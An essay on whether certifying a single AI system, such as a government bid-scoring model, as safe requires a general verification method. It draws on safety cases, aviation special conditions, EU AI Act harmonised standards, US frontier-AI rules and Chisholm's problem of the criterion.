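# Whether certifying a particular AI system as safe requires a general method of verification

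## What it means to certify one AI system, and four meanings of a general method

Suppose a government department wants an AI model to help score the bids that companies submit for public contracts. A responsible body must first decide whether the department may use this model for this job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this kind as its case study. The decision is harder than it would be for a boiler or an airliner, because no agreed test for such models exists. The body can still study this particular model by running it on old bids, trying to trick it, and questioning the developer about its training. The dispute is over whether any amount of such study could justify the verdict "safe for this job", or whether the body first needs a method that works for AI systems in general.

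Some people think a general method of verification has to come first. Others think evidence about a single system can be enough, and still others think nobody can certify an advanced AI system at all. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "certify", "safe" and especially "general method" each have more than one meaning.

### What a certificate claims

Certification here means a public statement by a responsible body, on which others may rely, that a named system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The department and the losing bidders will act on a certificate without redoing the work behind it, so a developer's private belief that its model is harmless does not count as certification. In American civil aviation, as Rushby (2015) describes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the Federal Aviation Administration and the manufacturer of a new aircraft type first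 settle which regulations apply, along with any special conditions for that type. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets them.

Verification is narrower. It means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets a stated specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, a specification for the bid scorer might require that two bids identical except for the bidder's name receive scores no more than one point apart. A tester could check this requirement, at least for a sample of bids, by feeding the model such pairs.

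A system can pass verification and still do harm if the specification was wrong. Rushby noted in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements for systems that run on software, but none to faulty software.

Specifying an AI model's behaviour is itself a problem. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and find out afterwards what it can do, rather than building it line by line to a full description of its behaviour. Naming the system is also difficult, because the owner of an AI application often depends on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. A careful certificate would therefore have to name a version and lapse when the version changes.

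A certificate also has an operating domain, the stated range of uses, inputs and surroundings that the safety claim covers. For the bid scorer, this might be written bids in English for contracts below a certain value, with an official who reads every ranking before acting on it. If a hospital used the same model to suggest drug doses, the certificate would not cover that use.

The last term to define is "safe". To show that a system will never do harm, an assessor would have to think of every circumstance it might meet and everything that might go wrong. Rushby observes that both sets of possibilities are potentially infinite, while people have finite resources to explore them. So "safe" always means acceptably safe for a particular use, in a particular environment, at a stated level of confidence.

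The longer phrase contains two separate quantities, the risk that people will accept and the confidence that the real risk is below it. Kelly's lecture slides *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) give an example of acceptable risk for a control system with three hazards. Its designers must eliminate one hazard, keep another below one chance in a million per year, and keep the third below one in a thousand per year. The one-in-a-million limit applies to catastrophic hazards, and lesser harms get looser limits.

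Let *p* be the true yearly probability of the harm within the operating domain, and *r* the limit. The certifier asserts, with confidence *c*, that *p* < *r*. An assessor with ten years of operating data and one with an afternoon of tests can agree on *r* but be justified in holding very different values of *c*. Evidence affects *c*, while the choice of *r* depends largely on what risk people will tolerate and need not be a single number. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, describe how British safety regulation divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and negligible. An operator may run a tolerable risk only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

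### The safety case

A body that certifies one system at a time needs to see the reasons for thinking that system is safe, set out so that others can challenge them. Many British industries present these reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. The standard wording comes from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the ministry's online guidance, states that the argument must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular application and operating environment.

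The main claim of a safety case might be that the bid scorer is acceptably safe for ranking small contracts under an official's review. Smaller claims support it, for instance that a bidder cannot steer the score with instructions hidden in the bid, or that officials notice a bad ranking when they see one. Test results and other evidence support the smaller claims, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Kelly calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained". Rushby writes that the engineers who developed the format aimed for strong support rather than proof, because they knew that nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size.

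Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, and the accident led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Accounts differ slightly on when safety cases became compulsory. Sujan and colleagues trace the requirement to the Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965. Rushby dates the practice to the 1950s and the legal duty to 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also gives 1965.

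Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. That changed in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers could find no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. AI researchers have adopted the term since 2024, and Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

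### Four things that "a general method" can mean

A safety case concerns one system, but inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess each nuclear safety case with the help of a set of general Safety Assessment Principles. Whether those principles count as a general method depends on what "general method" means. Someone who says that nobody can certify the bid scorer without a general method could mean any of four things, and someone who disagrees may have a different meaning in mind.

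The most demanding meaning is a *decision procedure*, an algorithm that, given any system, always answers correctly whether it is safe. For example, in the simplest kind of truss, a frame of straight bars pinned together at their ends, an engineer who knows the shape and the loads can find the force in every bar by solving linear equations, then compare each force with what the bar can bear. For every idealised truss of that kind, the calculation ends and correctly shows whether any bar carries too much. But the equations leave out rust, bad welds and barge collisions, and nobody has a decision procedure for whether a bridge is safe. Whether one could exist for AI systems is a question of undecidability, the mathematical finding that for some questions no algorithm can answer every instance correctly.

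A *common standard* is one set of requirements and tests, fixed in advance and applied to every system of a kind. American steamboats had a rudimentary one from 1852, when a federal law required their boilers to have a safety valve and pass a water-pressure test. The DO-178C guidelines for commercial aircraft software set 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software must meet. Unlike a decision procedure, a standard can be wrong in some cases and still be useful. Software might meet all 71 objectives and still contain a dangerous fault, or miss one and be harmless.

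An *evidence criterion* is a general account of what counts as enough evidence that a system is safe. Medicine has something close to one. Regulators look for randomized controlled trials with enough patients that the result is unlikely to be due to luck, and they weigh the drug's benefit against its side effects. The same criterion applies even to a newly created molecule.

Engineers have found it hard to produce an equivalent for safety arguments. Developers who work under Defence Standard 00-56 must support their safety claims with evidence, but *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on one edition of the standard, calls the question of how much evidence is enough one of the subtlest in constructing a safety argument. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found that many of them had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case.

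Finally, there is a *reliability record*, a known history of how often assessments of this type have been right. A medicines regulator could compile one by counting the drugs it has approved and how many of them it later withdrew as unsafe. A count of accidents is weaker, though people often treat the two as the same. British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade starting in 1866 to 317 in the decade starting in 1886, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even as working pressures rose, according to figures that Rushby quotes from an 1899 assessment. This is good evidence that the whole regime of design, operation and inspection was working. But it doesn't show how often inspectors were right to pass a boiler, because the figures don't separate the boilers that had passed inspection from the rest.

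A body can have a general method in one of the four senses and lack it in another, and aircraft software is the clearest case. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as a way of meeting its regulations, so a common standard exists. Results have been very good since the early versions of the 1980s, which gives the guidelines at least the beginnings of a reliability record. But they lack a stated rationale for why meeting their objectives should be enough. Rushby, who admires the results of present practices, concedes that "we do not really know why they are effective".

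The gap matters mainly when a developer wants to try something new. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer explains how they will satisfy the safety objectives, but the developer has no official explanation of the ordinary methods to compare them with. It is also unclear how far the record of earlier systems applies to a new kind of system.

Industries that use safety cases write down their reasoning but have little data on whether doing so works. Sujan and colleagues found that these industries had adopted safety cases because explicit reasoning seemed plainly better than implicit reasoning, and that no empirical evidence showed regulation with safety cases to be more effective than regulation without them.

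### Two questions from the theory of knowledge

The three positions on certifying AI parallel an old dispute about knowledge. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982) set out that dispute in *The Problem of the Criterion* through two questions, what we know and how we are to decide whether we know.

It can seem that neither question can be answered before the other. Chisholm called those who start with the second question methodists. They adopt a criterion of knowledge and use it to find out what they know. Particularists start with particular things they take themselves to know and work out criteria from those (particularism in ethics is a different theory). The sceptic accepts that neither question can be answered before the other and concludes that nobody can answer either.

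For AI the questions become "which systems are safe?" and "how are we to decide whether a system is safe?". A methodist would have the certifying body settle the method before assessing the bid scorer. A particularist thinks the body can learn from evidence about the scorer that it is safe for this job, and that general criteria are developed from such cases. A sceptic holds that we can trust a method only if it gives the right verdicts on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, but that without a trusted method nobody knows whether any advanced system is safe, so the certificate has no basis.

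Chisholm's criterion is closest to an evidence criterion, and he was not considering standards committees or accident statistics, so the parallel is loose in this respect. A methodist about AI may want only a common standard, which a committee can write without settling any theory of evidence. A particularist who rejects the demand for one may still refuse to trust an assessor with no reliability record.

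## The view that a common standard must come first

Methodists about certification think nobody should certify the bid scorer until there is a common standard for models that do its kind of work. They can admit that assessors may learn a great deal about a model by studying it, but they deny that this knowledge can support a certificate on its own.

### Why the requirements should come first

People who choose their tests after seeing the results can make almost any system look safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a one in ten chance of passing any given test by luck. If the certifying body names one test beforehand, the model has a 10 percent chance of being certified. If the developer may run ten independent tests and then argue that whichever one the model passed is the one that matters, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team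 that has spent a year on a model will easily find reasons to think that the tests the model failed were badly designed. Medical researchers guard against the same temptation by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

Methodists also appeal to fairness. If a certifying body asks one company for five tests and its competitor for fifty, the competitor has a legitimate complaint, even if both models are safe. The unfairness is worse if neither company can find out what the body requires.

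*What Should Be Done* (Dean Ball, 2026) describes American developers in that position in June 2026. Ball had contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he moved to OpenAI, and he wrote that the essay was not OpenAI's view. An executive order had just set up a testing programme for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The programme was officially voluntary, but Ball argued that it worked as a licensing system. The government had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and at its request OpenAI was limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of companies. According to Ball, nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to show to gain a general release. He predicted that officials would refuse every request until someone wrote a standard. OpenAI has an interest in quicker approvals, but the complaint doesn't depend on that.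 Without a stated threshold, officials can't show that they were right to approve a model if it later does harm, so refusing is safer for them however safe the model is.

A common standard also lets outsiders who rely on the certificate, such as a company that has lost a contract, check it for themselves. If the certificate means that the model met forty listed requirements, the company can read them and pay someone to repeat a test, whereas it can only trust the experts if the certificate means that they studied the model and were satisfied.

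This is why someone can know that a system is safe and still be unable to certify it. A teacher may know that a pupil speaks fluent French, but she can't award the pupil a national diploma on that basis, because employers who have never met her rely on the diploma to mean that the pupil passed the same examination as everyone else. An engineer who has worked on one system for ten years may be in the same position, because much of what she knows comes from experience that she can't hand over to a losing bidder.

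The distinction lets methodists accept that experts can know a particular system is safe while still demanding a standard. But it shows only that a certifier must have reasons that other people can check, and a written safety case for one system can supply those. Readers of a safety case need a criterion for judging whether its evidence is enough, but that criterion is not a fixed list of tests. The main advantage of a common standard here is that outsiders can check a list of requirements far more easily than they can follow a long argument about one unfamiliar model.

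The argument about choosing tests afterwards has a similar limit. The certifying body could prevent this by fixing tests for just the bid scorer before anyone saw results. Only the argument from fairness directly supports applying the same requirements to several systems.

### Whether "safe" means anything without a standard

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, the AI risk researcher David Manheim (2023) argued that checking a model's safety without a standard is "meaningless", because verification presupposes requirements that the system could fail to meet. He gave the example of a metal rod that its manufacturer rates to bear a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures. A tester can load the rod and see whether it stays within its limits, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another.

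Manheim wrote that language models had nothing like this. Nobody had set down what a model must and must not do, or where people must not use it. Developers did practise red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and it covered many known kinds of failure. But the testers had no list, agreed in advance, of what to check. Manheim concluded that a model released without a standard or clear instructions about where it may be used is unsafe.

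Readers raised some good objections under the post. One imagined two identical rods, only one of which has a safety standard, and pointed out that a car built with either would be equally safe. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears. A third asked how anyone could discuss whether a standard was good enough if talk of safety made no sense without one. Another objection was that if skilled testers try to make GPT-4 do something dangerous and fail, that is at least some evidence that it is hard to do.

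Manheim answered that he was concerned with what people can claim to know, and that some things are safe despite our ignorance. He accepted that even an informal idea of failure would do if it was concrete enough. He also offered a longer title for the post, to the effect that people can't call a system safe in some respect unless they can say what would count as unsafe in that respect.

In this form the claim is hard to deny, but it no longer supports methodism, because it requires a specification only for the system in question. The department could write one for the bid scorer alone, including the one-point limit for bids that differ only in the bidder's name. Manheim's argument does work against the companies he was criticizing, which call a model safe without ever having said what would make it unsafe.

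### How anyone could know that the standard is right

Chisholm objected that every methodist begins with a criterion that is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". He had in mind John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it is suitably related to the believer's sensations, but never explained how he arrived at that rule. David Hume then applied the rule so strictly that he could know little beyond his own sensations. Similarly, a badly chosen safety standard could fail nearly every system, including ones that people have used for years without harm.

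A standards committee faces the sceptic's circle in practice. To check its requirements for models that score bids, it has to try them on some models already known to be safe. If nobody can know that a model is safe until there is a standard, the committee has no such models to use.

Even in aviation, this kind of validation has hardly happened. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, report that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. The two NASA researchers don't think the industry's good safety record settles the question, because the software may be safe due to the care of its developers, who also happen to follow the standard. Several participants at a workshop the researchers organised thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Accidents are often too rare for a useful comparison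 between standards, and companies may be unwilling to share their fault records.

The requirements also address safety only indirectly. The objectives in DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines, concern things like whether someone reviewed the software's requirements and how much of its structure the tests covered. None of them directly measures what the software contributes to the aircraft's safety. Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is therefore an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the right data.

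Methodists can reply that a standard may work in more than one way. Graydon and Holloway themselves list four. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe. It might make developers less likely to commit certain known mistakes, or it might teach good practice and keep incompetent developers out. Or it might let certifiers insist on a safer design by giving them the power to refuse approval. A standard could give certifiers this leverage even if its requirements were vague and let some unsafe systems through.

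That benefit is real, but leverage makes systems safer only if the assessors can tell that a given system is acceptably safe, or that another design would be safer. They must therefore already be able to judge particular systems without relying on the standard, which methodists can't easily accept.

The reply about known mistakes is stronger. It is much easier to know that a system was unsafe, once it has hurt someone, than to know that a system is safe. A committee can therefore collect accidents and write a requirement against each cause, and the resulting standard isn't arbitrary. But the committee then learns about particular systems before writing the rule, which is the order Chisholm recommended. The method also depends on new systems failing in the same ways as old ones. Graydon and Holloway mention a possible rule against most backward jumps in a program. It might have prevented errors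 in assembly language, where programmers write instructions close to those of the machine, but it couldn't be applied to most modern languages.

Another possible reply is that some arbitrariness is harmless. It doesn't matter much whether a country drives on the left or the right, so long as everyone does the same. Likewise, it may not matter whether the bid scorer's limit is one point or one and a half, if every company faces the same limit and knows it in advance. This is a fair defence of exact thresholds, but it can't justify the whole standard, because a body that certified models by lottery would also treat every applicant alike.

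Finally, methodists can point out that Chisholm admits his own position begs the question, as he thinks every answer to the problem must. So in theory methodism may be no worse off. But a certifying body must be able to find and correct errors in its standard, and it can find them only by looking at how particular systems turned out. Ball's essay supports this. He wants clear and predictable rules, but he also thinks that developers learn what good safety practice looks like from real use, and that a standard written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. Methodism is therefore most defensible when the certifying body treats its standard as provisional and plans from the start to collect data that could show it is wrong.

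### European standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act is an attempt to put a common standard first. The Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, which turn those requirements into technical detail. Under Article 40, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the standard's reference appears in the Union's *Official Journal*, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains.

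EN 18286 is the first standard to get that far. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering the provider's quality management, including governance, documentation and control over how the company develops and maintains its systems. It applies to the company rather than to any one system, so a provider could meet all of it and still sell a recruitment model that ranks candidates badly.

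Standards more directly related to a system's safety are still being developed. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its publication date as January 2027. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that in such cases the committee will address any comments in the next version.

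In 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose opening recitals cite the delayed preparation of standards. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). This delay is a serious drawback of methodism, because companies go on selling the systems while the committees work. Insisting on the standard first can therefore mean a long period with neither a standard nor a duty to be assessed.

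The European procedure doesn't answer Chisholm's objection either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the Act. Nobody has to show that systems built to the standard cause less harm than others.

Under Article 43, providers often assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the rule for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may assess its own system or go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. For the other seven areas in Annex III, including hiring and policing, the European Union's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which providers assess their own systems. (The Digital Omnibus has amended the article, so some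 details may have changed.) The Act thus fixes the legal requirements in advance and, slowly, the technical ones, but each provider works out the risks of its own system and, in most areas, decides whether the system passes.

### One aircraft, one rule

American aviation law has a procedure for new products that existing standards don't adequately cover. Under 14 C.F.R. § 21.16, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for an aircraft if it finds that its regulations lack adequate safety standards because of a "novel or unusual design feature". Section 11.19 defines a special condition as "a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design". It must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary regulations.

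For example, the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* for the Javelin Model 100, a small jet, include special conditions on its flight performance, flight characteristics and operating limits. The FAA also proposed special conditions for a Cessna 525 that a company had modified with winglets and an active system to reduce wing loads. British regulators have a similar power, which the UK CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions* extends to products with an unconventional intended use and to cases where experience with similar products has shown that unsafe conditions may develop.

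Special conditions meet several of the methodists' demands without a common standard for the new feature. The manufacturer can't pick its requirements after seeing the test results, and outsiders can read what the aircraft had to satisfy. Yet nobody has to foresee every future aeroplane design. A common standard sometimes develops later from individual cases. In 2009 the FAA's *Certification of Turbojets* proposed general rules for light jets, partly to avoid processing special conditions and exemptions for each jet.

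Methodists can reasonably reply that the FAA can demand an *equivalent* level of safety only because its regulations already set a level. When an aeroplane gets new winglets, the ordinary rules still cover the engines, the brakes and most of the rest. There is no comparable body of accepted rules for AI models that score bids, so special conditions for one would have nothing to be equivalent to. Special conditions show that a common standard needn't cover everything in advance, but a regulator may still need one.

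### Three properties instead of a checklist

A group that included NASA and FAA staff has tried to find the least that a general criterion could contain. The FAA wanted to generalise its existing objectives for software and hardware into a small set, and the group arrived at three Overarching Properties. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), give them as follows:

- *Intent*: the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
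- *Correctness*: the finished system does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the system that the record doesn't call for has no unacceptable impact.

For the bid scorer, Intent would mean that the department had written down everything it needed from the model, and Correctness would mean that the model's scoring met those requirements. Innocuity would be the hard one to show, because a general-purpose language model can also write code, invent facts and follow instructions it finds in a document. None of this is part of scoring bids, so the developer would have to show that none of it could do unacceptable harm.

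The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write fixed criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties. Case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, so in 2019 the group published the properties alone. Applicants who use them must propose their own objectives and justify them. Daw and Holloway think checklists work well in mature fields, where people agree on what a system has to achieve and how to show it, but not for emerging technology. Only a set of three questions remains fixed, and an assessor still has to judge, case by case, how much evidence is enough to answer them.

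The questions can still expose gaps. When researchers applied them to a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery, they could establish Innocuity but couldn't fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because their data weren't representative enough.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried a harder case for the FAA. They imagined a system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing, and assigned it the most demanding assurance level, which is for failures that could be catastrophic. They started with a general argument for neural networks in aircraft. The engineers on each project must support its premises with evidence they choose themselves.

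The researchers had to change the general argument because of the example. A neural network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it hasn't seen before, and the component that contains it cannot detect the error. The researchers therefore used three redundant units to read the runway and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagreed for ten cycles in a row. They then revised a premise of the general argument so that safeguards elsewhere in the aircraft could count. Here, too, a particular case improved the general method, even though the method had come first. The researchers add that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the argument. Their report isn't FAA policy, and Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* likewise states that the document defining the properties is not official guidance.

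### American laws, the White House accord and the auditors

American rules for frontier AI fix much less in advance. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, in 2025. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) describes it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies may verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 requires companies to explain their practices but lets them decide which practices are appropriate. The state still has to decide basic matters, such as how detailed a company's published framework must be.

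Singer and colleagues regard this as a strength of the law. AI changes so fast that rules written too early might entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. A methodist could accept that as a way to reach a standard, but would have to add that nobody can certify anything in the meantime. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

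At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. It is voluntary and creates no certification process, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a committee of independent directors to follow up on the findings.

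The accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, who is qualified to do it, what makes an auditor independent, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating "as intended", which leaves the company to decide what its controls are meant to do. Two auditors could examine the same model in different ways and reach opposite conclusions while both complying with the accord. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so a common standard may follow.

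Until it does, the choice of auditor matters a great deal, and the companies make that choice. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crash of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once. Penalties in accounting can be small too. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine.

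This seems to favour methodism, since an auditor with detailed tests to follow has less room to attract clients by being lenient. But Scholl was criticising a proposal by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom that already includes government standards. The government would set the safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them, and participating developers would gain some protection from liability. Scholl expects those organisations to compete on speed and cost while doing the minimum that the government requires. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would also remove the competition that Fathom hopes will produce better tests. A fixed standard might stop auditors from doing less than it requires, but on Scholl's account they would have little reason to do more.

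## The view that particular systems can be known to be safe first

People rode in lifts long before anyone wrote a standard for them, and a passenger who had used the same lift every day for years had some reason to trust it. Particularists about certification think people could have similar grounds for trusting the bid scorer. The philosophical argument for starting with particular cases comes from Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion*, which he gave as a lecture in 1973 and later included in his 1982 book. He was responding to a puzzle that ancient Greek sceptics had posed.

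### From Sextus to Chisholm

The best-known ancient version of the puzzle is by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic. His opponents, the Stoics and the Epicureans, believed that people have a criterion of truth, a means of telling true impressions from false ones. The Stoics thought that certain very clear impressions guarantee their own truth. *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge* (Floridi, 1993) quotes Sextus's reply that people disagree about whether there is a criterion, and can settle the disagreement only with a criterion they have already accepted. Sextus wouldn't let his opponents assume one. If they defended their criterion by appealing to another, he would ask what supported that one, and so on for ever.

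The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* connects this strategy with an earlier sceptic, Agrippa. Anyone who defends a claim must keep giving new reasons forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop at something unsupported. Suppose a losing bidder asks the certifying body why it trusts its tests. The body might cite a study that validated them, and the bidder can ask why it trusts the study. The body might instead say that safe models pass the tests, but if it knows those models are safe only because they passed, it has argued in a circle. Or it might say that every competent tester accepts the tests, and give no further reason.

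Sextus found the arguments for and against a criterion equally plausible and suspended judgement on whether there is one. His position is milder than that of Chisholm's sceptic, who concludes that nobody can know anything.

Montaigne revived the puzzle in the late sixteenth century and compared it to a wheel. Chisholm paraphrases Montaigne's version, which goes roughly like this:

1. To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure for telling true appearances from false ones.
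2. To know whether the procedure is a good one, we have to know whether it really tells them apart.
3. To know that, we must already know which appearances are true and which are false.
4. But by step 1, we can't know which are true and which are false without a procedure.

Chisholm explains the difficulty with a pile of apples, an image he takes from Descartes. Someone who wants to throw out the bad apples before they spoil the good ones can do so easily, because people know how good and bad apples look, feel and taste. Beliefs are much harder to sort. Most people would recommend careful observation, logic and the theory of probability. If asked how they know that these methods are the best, they can only answer that the methods produce good beliefs, and to see that, they must already be able to tell good beliefs from bad ones. The sceptic then asks why they needed a method at all.

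Floridi thinks the circle is less of a threat than it seems, because it shows only that people can't defend a theory of knowledge without assuming part of what they want to prove. It doesn't directly show that they lack knowledge. This distinction helps a certifying body little, because the body has to defend its methods to the people who will rely on the certificate.

### Chisholm's case for particularism

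Chisholm's heroes are the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid and the twentieth-century English philosopher G. E. Moore. Reid compared a bad philosophical theory to a wrong road. A sensible traveller may follow it without suspicion while it is smooth, but when it ends in a coal pit, he knows he has made a mistake. Reid thought Hume's strict rule about sensations was such a road.

Moore made a similar point by raising his hand. He said he knew that it was a hand, and that any theory implying he didn't know this must be wrong. A defender of such a theory can agree with Moore that if the theory is true, nobody knows that this is a hand. The defender accepts the theory and concludes that nobody knows. Moore rejects the theory because he thinks it is plainly less credible than his claim to know that this is a hand. In the same way, if a new safety standard failed every lift in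 the country, most engineers would suspect the standard before they suspected the lifts.

This view rejects the first step of the circle. According to Chisholm, people can know that something is a hand without applying any test or criterion. He quotes Spinoza's remark that in order to know, "there is no need to know that we know". People may well use a reliable method to recognise hands, but they needn't have identified it or proved it reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that if the Epicureans were right that perception is a criterion of truth, a sceptic who suspends judgement on the matter still has that criterion as long as he can see.

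Chisholm thinks people should sometimes doubt what strikes them as obvious. He borrows from Augustine the principle that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them. He treats the senses as "innocent until there is some positive reason" to think them guilty on a particular occasion. Someone who remembers being drugged an hour ago has such a reason, but the general fact that people sometimes hallucinate is not one, because it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong now. Chisholm says the same about memory.

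Chisholm preferred this lenient rule to W. K. Clifford's stricter one, that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains that he followed William James in recognising two intellectual duties, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. People who believed nothing would make no mistakes, but they would fail in the first duty. Similarly, a certifying body that refuses every application will never approve an unsafe model, but it will also keep out safe models that could have done some good.

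Once people have some good apples, they can look for what those apples have in common. Chisholm compares this to how Aristotle worked out the rules of logic by fitting them to arguments he could already see were good or bad. Chisholm's first attempt at a rule about memory is that if someone clearly seems to remember that something was so, then it is beyond reasonable doubt for her that it was. He calls this "much too latitudinarian", meaning too permissive, and says it will need more and more conditions. For decades, colleagues and students attacked his definitions at weekly seminars, and he came back the next week with amended ones. A humorous dictionary of philosophers' names defined "to chisholm" as to keep making small alterations to a definition. Particularists expect safety standards to develop in much the same way.

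Chisholm also distinguished several grades of support for a belief. A proposition has some presumption in its favour if it is more reasonable to believe it than to believe the opposite. His example is that each of us will be alive in an hour. A proposition is evident if it is beyond reasonable doubt and it is also better to rely on it when making decisions than not to. After an afternoon of tests, a certifying body may have some presumption that the bid scorer is safe. A certificate needs support closer to the evident, because others will base their decisions on it.

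### From hands to safety cases

Chisholm's presumption of innocence covers the senses and memory people use to judge things, not the things they judge, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to AI systems. A boiler inspector may trust her eyes and her pressure gauge until she has a reason not to, but she may not presume that the boiler is safe in the same way. Developers who write a safety case likewise have to give positive evidence that their system is safe, and a lack of evidence against it isn't enough. Particularists should therefore claim that evidence about one model can be good enough to show it is safe before there is a general method, rather than that a model should be presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

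Safety cases fit this claim well, because each one concerns a particular system in a particular setting. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) connects them with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who has influenced safety engineers. Toulmin held that the standards for judging arguments are in practice "field-dependent", so an argument that would satisfy a court might not satisfy a chemist. He also thought that the usual division into premises and conclusions was too crude, because the parts of an argument have different functions.

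A safety case for the bid scorer might contain the claim that a bidder's name makes no real difference to its score. The data would be the results of a test on thousands of pairs of bids that differed only in the name. Toulmin would then ask for a *warrant*, a statement of why these data support the claim, such as that the test bids resemble those companies will submit next year. The argument would also need a qualifier, such as "very probably", and conditions of rebuttal under which the conclusion would fail, such as a company describing its history in so much detail that the model can recognise it without the name.

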